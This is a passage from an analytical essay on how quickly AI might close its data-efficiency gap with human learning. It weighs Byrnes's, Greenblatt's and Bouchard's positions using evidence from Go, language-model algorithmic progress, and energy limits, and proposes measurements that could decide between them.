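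Byrnes doubts that this would work for brain-like AI. A person who hears something baffling asks what it means, while a language model learns to repeat it, and he thinks a module for automatic imitation would interfere with understanding. Greenblatt answered that developers only need some way to benefit from human data. He guesses that even a brain-like system would do better after 10^26 FLOP of imitation on the best material. Developers would surely try this, since they already have the models and the text. But reinforcement learning also shows how fast a successful combination can spread. Starting from a language model would make the first version more useful, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the later steps.

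Researchers could demonstrate a new method in a tiny experiment and still need a far larger system to match a person. They often discover ideas in such experiments, and Byrnes expects the important ones to come from people who publish work on toy models. Greenblatt estimates that a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime of computation, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and will cost about $30,000 in 2030. A small group could find an algorithm that matched people with that much computation without anyone noticing. If the algorithm needed 1,000 times as much, the run would have cost $200 million in 2025, which only a few companies could have paid.

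### Evidence from Go

Go is one of the few fields where researchers can see how much compute it takes to pass through the human range. Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations (SD) among human players, and estimates that each tenfold increase in AlphaZero's compute added 2 to 4 SD. He places a skilled player 2 SD above the median and strongly superhuman play at 7.5 SD, which is 3 SD above the best human. Going from skilled to strongly superhuman play, a difference of 5.5 SD, would take 24 to 560 times as much compute, which Greenblatt gives as roughly 30 to 300 times.

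Part of Greenblatt's evidence comes from the training of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor. Between hours 15 and 40 of one run, it went from about the level of the world's 1,000th-best player to somewhat better than the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with slightly less than three times the compute, a rate of more than 4 per tenfold increase. Greenblatt thinks this overstates the pace, because progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. The final version used a larger network and apparently needed more compute to reach the same levels. He also suspects that the original AlphaGo, which started by imitating human games, went through the human range much more slowly.

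Byrnes thinks a brain-like AI could go from unimpressive to superintelligent in a single training run. The same record gives his view some support, since 25 hours is not long.

How long a 300-fold increase takes depends on how much compute the first human-level AI uses. If it already uses all of the largest cluster, and effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a 300-fold increase takes 2.2 years and a 30-fold increase takes 1.3 years. But if it needs only the 2 × 10^22 FLOP that Byrnes expects, a 300-fold increase brings the total to 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a third of what GPT-4 used, so a large developer could supply it immediately. The Go figures therefore suggest a gradual takeoff only if Greenblatt is also right that early versions will be very inefficient.

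General ability may also respond to compute differently from Go. Greenblatt expects a tenfold increase in compute to add only about 1.2 standard deviations when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Gaining 5.5 standard deviations would then take a 38,000-fold increase, or four years at 14-fold annual growth. He also thinks 4 to 6 standard deviations per tenfold increase is conceivable, partly because he thinks a human brain ten times the size might gain about 4 standard deviations in IQ. At that rate, the same gain would take 8 to 24 times the compute, or about a year of growth.

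Byrnes prefers a different comparison with Go, in which today's language models are like the older Go programs, which played fairly well, and the future method is like AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt replied that in that case, language models would automate a lot of human work first, and the new method would then need a year or two and vast computing resources to beat the best people. That would be faster than the 6.6 years calculated from the baseline rate, but very different from a superintelligence appearing on a few chips in an obscure lab.

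### How soon a new idea runs out

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses the history of language models to test two views of machine learning. In the first, researchers who take up a new approach soon get close to the best it can do with the available data and hardware. In the second, they face a long list of small improvements that take thousands of person-years to find and add up to orders of magnitude. Byrnes thinks the history fits the first view better, because he finds less than a tenfold gain in the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling. He suggests that even the mistake Chinchilla scaling corrected lasted until 2022 mainly because it mattered little until training runs became huge.

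If a brain-like method saturated as quickly as language models did, most of the gap would close soon after its discovery. Byrnes calls this analogy fairly weak evidence, but he expects brain-like AI to improve even faster than language models did because it would not depend on collecting data and its training runs would be cheap enough to repeat many times.

The two NanoGPT competitions give mixed support for this reading. Most of the data savings in the Slowrun came within three weeks, which looks like quick saturation. In the speedrun, gains continued for nearly two years, which looks more like many small improvements, even though most of the ideas already existed elsewhere.

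For quick saturation to close the gap, the new method's ceiling must also be as high as the brain's efficiency. Language models may have saturated well below that level. Byrnes can assume a high enough ceiling because he imagines researchers finding the brain's own algorithm, but a method that captured half of the brain's tricks might level off while still 50 times less efficient than the brain.

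### When the trend consists of jumps

In the small experiments on progress from 2012 to 2023, the switch to the transformer accounted for most of the gains that researchers could explain. A smooth curve through those years may describe one large jump and some minor improvements. If jumps of that size came at random, about once every 11 years, the chance of another would be 37% within five years and 60% within ten. But that rate is based on a single jump, so the past trend is very weak evidence of when the next one will come.

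Greenblatt's own odds are lower. He gives about a 10% chance that a jump worth at least two years of progress (perhaps a 400-fold increase in effective compute) comes before AI can fully automate AI research, and a 20% chance that one comes before extreme superintelligence. He gives a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks.

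The transformer's estimated advantage at 2023 scale, 352-fold, is close to Greenblatt's threshold. The design appeared in 2017, and its advantage grew as developers spent years building larger clusters. A successor's advantage could grow faster because those clusters now exist. If a new design were 8 times as efficient in an experiment of 10^19 FLOP, and its advantage doubled with each tenfold increase in compute, roughly as the transformer's did, it would be about 1,000 times as efficient at 10^26 FLOP. A large company might make that increase in scale in a year, which would be sudden compared with the trend. Anyone who had plotted the results of the small experiments would still have had some warning.

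No such successor was visible when Byrnes published his essay in 2025. One commenter pointed out that several newer designs, including Mamba and RWKV, matched the transformer without substantially beating it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. Another replied that all these designs might share a limitation of the general approach. In that case a very different approach could still be much better.

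The gap might also close suddenly and without warning. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* predicts that its proposed training method would perform poorly until the end of a run and only then generalise well. The proposal is speculative, but if it is right, a developer who judged the method by early results would give up too soon.

Slow progress in the core algorithm is a bigger problem for the view that the gap will close gradually. At about 30% a year, a 1,000-fold gap takes 26 years to close, which leaves a lot of time for another discovery like the transformer. Anyone who accepts that rate should expect either a sudden jump or a long-lasting gap, unless they count better data as progress or expect AI to greatly speed up research on learning algorithms. Either assumption could support a gradual close within a decade, but counting better data is reasonable only for established expert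 work, not for learning an unfamiliar job.

Greenblatt could answer that a new method will improve faster in its early years than language models do now, which is plausible because the easiest improvements come first. But then we could no longer use the measured rates for language models to estimate how long the gap will take to close.

### The case for a lasting gap

In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025), Bouchard argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, and that AI can't do this. Bouchard accepts that AI's data efficiency has improved over the past decade, but thinks it is improving far too slowly to catch up with people's in the next decade.

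The main example is AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's system for the strategy game *StarCraft II*, which by Bouchard's figures played against itself for 60,000 years. Bouchard generously allows a professional player 23 years of practice, assuming 16 hours a day from birth to age 35, and gets a gap of more than 2,500-fold. The gap is sensitive to both numbers. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calculates only 13,300 years of self-play from the published training speed, which would reduce the gap to about 580-fold. If a person needs one year of play rather than 23, that lower figure would give a 13,300-fold gap.

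A better argument is that people can adapt to an AI after its training ends. AlphaStar played in a league with only 200 top players in each region, and some of them suspect its win rate levelled off because they met it repeatedly and learned how to beat it. Bouchard expects an AI to have the advantage in a five-game match, but a person to have it over a hundred games in a month. Many jobs also keep changing, and some leave hardly any data to learn from. Therapists rarely record their sessions, business negotiations happen in private, and nobody films people using obscure factory machines. An AI that needs thousands of times as much experience as a person may never get enough to learn such jobs.

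Bouchard also argues that more compute can't make up for this. The philosopher Toby Ord calculated that scaling up reinforcement learning for language models by as much again as developers already had would take five times the world's annual electricity generation. That is a serious objection to relying on more compute for that method. But as the forecaster David Mathers replied in the comments, a lot of progress comes from better algorithms, and nobody knows how much compute general intelligence would take.

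On this basis Bouchard put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000, and later put the chance before the end of 2034 below 1 in 5,000. Mathers, who thought AGI was probably 25 years away, found Bouchard far too confident. Two of Bouchard's supporting claims no longer hold. One was that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any academic field, but AI has since solved open problems in mathematics. The other was that AI systems couldn't do useful AI research, but METR now estimates that they have substantially sped up AI research at Anthropic.

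The claim about slow learning has held up better. Larger models need about a tenth as much data, but a comment on *Scaling hypothesis 2* puts the gap between AI and people at a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. Even with larger models and the other methods researchers have demonstrated, AI would still need at least 100 times as much text as a person.

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* is more optimistic, arguing that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and that familiar techniques could close most of the rest, usually by using more compute. Byrnes replied with a fairer version of the driving example, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, then gets 30 hours in a real car. No known program would drive as well as a person after that. If one existed, he argues, companies would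 have used it, because it would be much easier than what they do now. The post's author gave 60% odds that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could drive as well as a person after about two years of varied driving, which is still far more practice than a teenager gets.

### Powerful without being efficient

The same post argues that AI could automate jobs quickly even if it remained 100 times less data-efficient than people indefinitely, because a developer has to train a model only once and can then run many copies.

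For example, suppose a person learns a job in six months and an AI needs 100 times as much experience, or 50 years. If 100 copies can work under supervision and pool what they learn, they gather that experience in six months, and every later copy starts with it. An occupation with 100,000 workers produces 100,000 years of experience every year. If developers can record it, that is far more than the 1,250 years needed to cover even Bouchard's 2,500-fold gap. The gap matters much more in work that is rare, private or changes faster than the copies can collect experience, and people could keep an advantage there for a long time.

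Nathan Lambert, who works on open language models, made a similar point in June 2026. He thinks existing methods will make coming models extremely transformative, and that the field worries too much about matching human learning. Patel agreed that today's approach delivers a lot of value. But he replied that if inefficient models can already do this much, AIs that also learned as efficiently as people would be "far scarier and wilder", because they could think faster, coordinate better and train on far more data.

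Inefficient AI could also help close the gap. In *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion*, Forethought expects the first AI that matches human researchers to need more data than they do, but to make up for it by running more copies and thinking faster. Forethought expects progress to accelerate even if the lack of better human data makes each step beyond the human level take 50% longer, because the slowdown is about the same at every step. One reader of Patel's essay called it circular to rely on systems without human-like learning to discover human-like learning. Another answered that an inefficient search can still find an efficient solution, though at great expense.

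Even if the gap closes gradually, it could close quickly and do harm. Greenblatt thinks takeoff will probably take six months to a few years, with some chance of about a decade. *AI 2027* describes a world that changes radically within months as language models improve continuously. If AI keeps speeding up research, a gap worth 6.6 years of past progress might close in two years without any single discovery standing out.

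### Past the brain's efficiency

There is no obvious reason for progress to stop at the brain's level. Forethought estimates that training could become another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude more efficient after that. People spend only a small part of their lives in focused study, and much of their learning material is poor. The brain also has to satisfy biological constraints, and people can share what they know only through language. The large differences in ability between people suggest that evolution's blind search did not find the best possible design.

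These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't measure it, and Forethought calls the estimate rough. If it is right, the extra room is worth 9 to 22 years of progress at the baseline rate, or 5 to 13 years at sixfold a year. That could be longer than it takes to reach the brain's efficiency.

In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Jacob Cannell argues from hardware limits that takeoff would be slower, because the brain's energy use is already within about a factor of ten of the physical minimum for its size. By his estimate, the brain's wiring needs about 1 watt to carry its signals reliably and its synapses need 0.1 to 1 watt, compared with the roughly 10 watts he assumes it uses. Computers that matched the brain would therefore already have made most of the improvement physics allows. If the brain used a million times more energy than physics requires, those computers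 would still have about two decades of improvement ahead, which an intelligence explosion could compress into a short time.

The two estimates mostly concern different things. Cannell's limits apply to the energy each operation needs, and his article leaves out the efficiency of learned software. Forethought's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude concern how much an AI could learn from each operation. So the brain's hardware could be nearly perfect even if it runs a wasteful algorithm on poor data.

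Forethought and Cannell also partly agree about hardware. Forethought expects room for about two more orders of magnitude of improvement in the present kind of chip, and Cannell puts the graphics chips of 2021 one or two orders of magnitude from their limits. Forethought gets to six orders of magnitude by assuming that chips could approach Landauer's limit, the least energy that erasing a bit can take. Cannell objects that this minimum applies only to a bit that is wrong half the time or takes forever to switch. By his figures, more reliable bits take roughly 5 to 50 times as much energy, which removes about one or two orders of magnitude from Forethought's six, before counting the energy used by the wires.

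Even at Cannell's limits, energy alone would not keep AI near the human level, because developers could go far beyond it by using more power. He calculates that a brain-like computer running a thousand times faster than the brain, which nobody has built, would use about 10 kilowatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a thousand hours of thought would cost a dollar.

### What evidence would decide between them

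Byrnes's position is the hardest to test because he expects the important method to look unimpressive until shortly before the gap closes, so a lack of visible progress is not evidence against him. The clearest evidence against him would be a language model doing something he thinks no amount of scaling will allow, such as founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human help. That would also count heavily against Bouchard. If language models stalled on such projects despite much more compute, both positions would look more credible.

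The spending on AI so far slightly supports Greenblatt's view. He argues that people who expected a small team to suddenly build superintelligence had no reason to predict enormous investment beforehand, while people who expected a gradual takeoff did. He counts this as only two-to-one evidence, which would hardly change the view of someone already confident.

If Greenblatt is right, parts of a new method should be useful before the whole method exists. Researchers can test this by adding lasting memory, learned simulations and other brain-like components to language models one at a time. Steady gains would support his view. If a new design's advantage over the transformer instead grew with every increase in scale, that would suggest a jump was under way, even if the first results were modest.

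The most useful measurement would be how much experience each year's best AI needs to learn something new. Every year, researchers could invent games and jobs that appear in no training data, and record how much practice people and models need to reach the same standard. Operating an unfamiliar robot arm would make a good task, since Patel notes that a person can learn it within hours. Long contests like Bouchard's hundred games, against people who adapt, would show whether the model keeps learning.

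If the amount of practice models need fell by a similar factor every year, the gap would be closing gradually, and that factor would provide the rate now missing for converting gaps in data into years of progress. If the amount hardly changed while scores on other tests kept rising, Bouchard would be right. If it fell 100-fold between one generation of models and the next, that would be the sudden change Byrnes expects.
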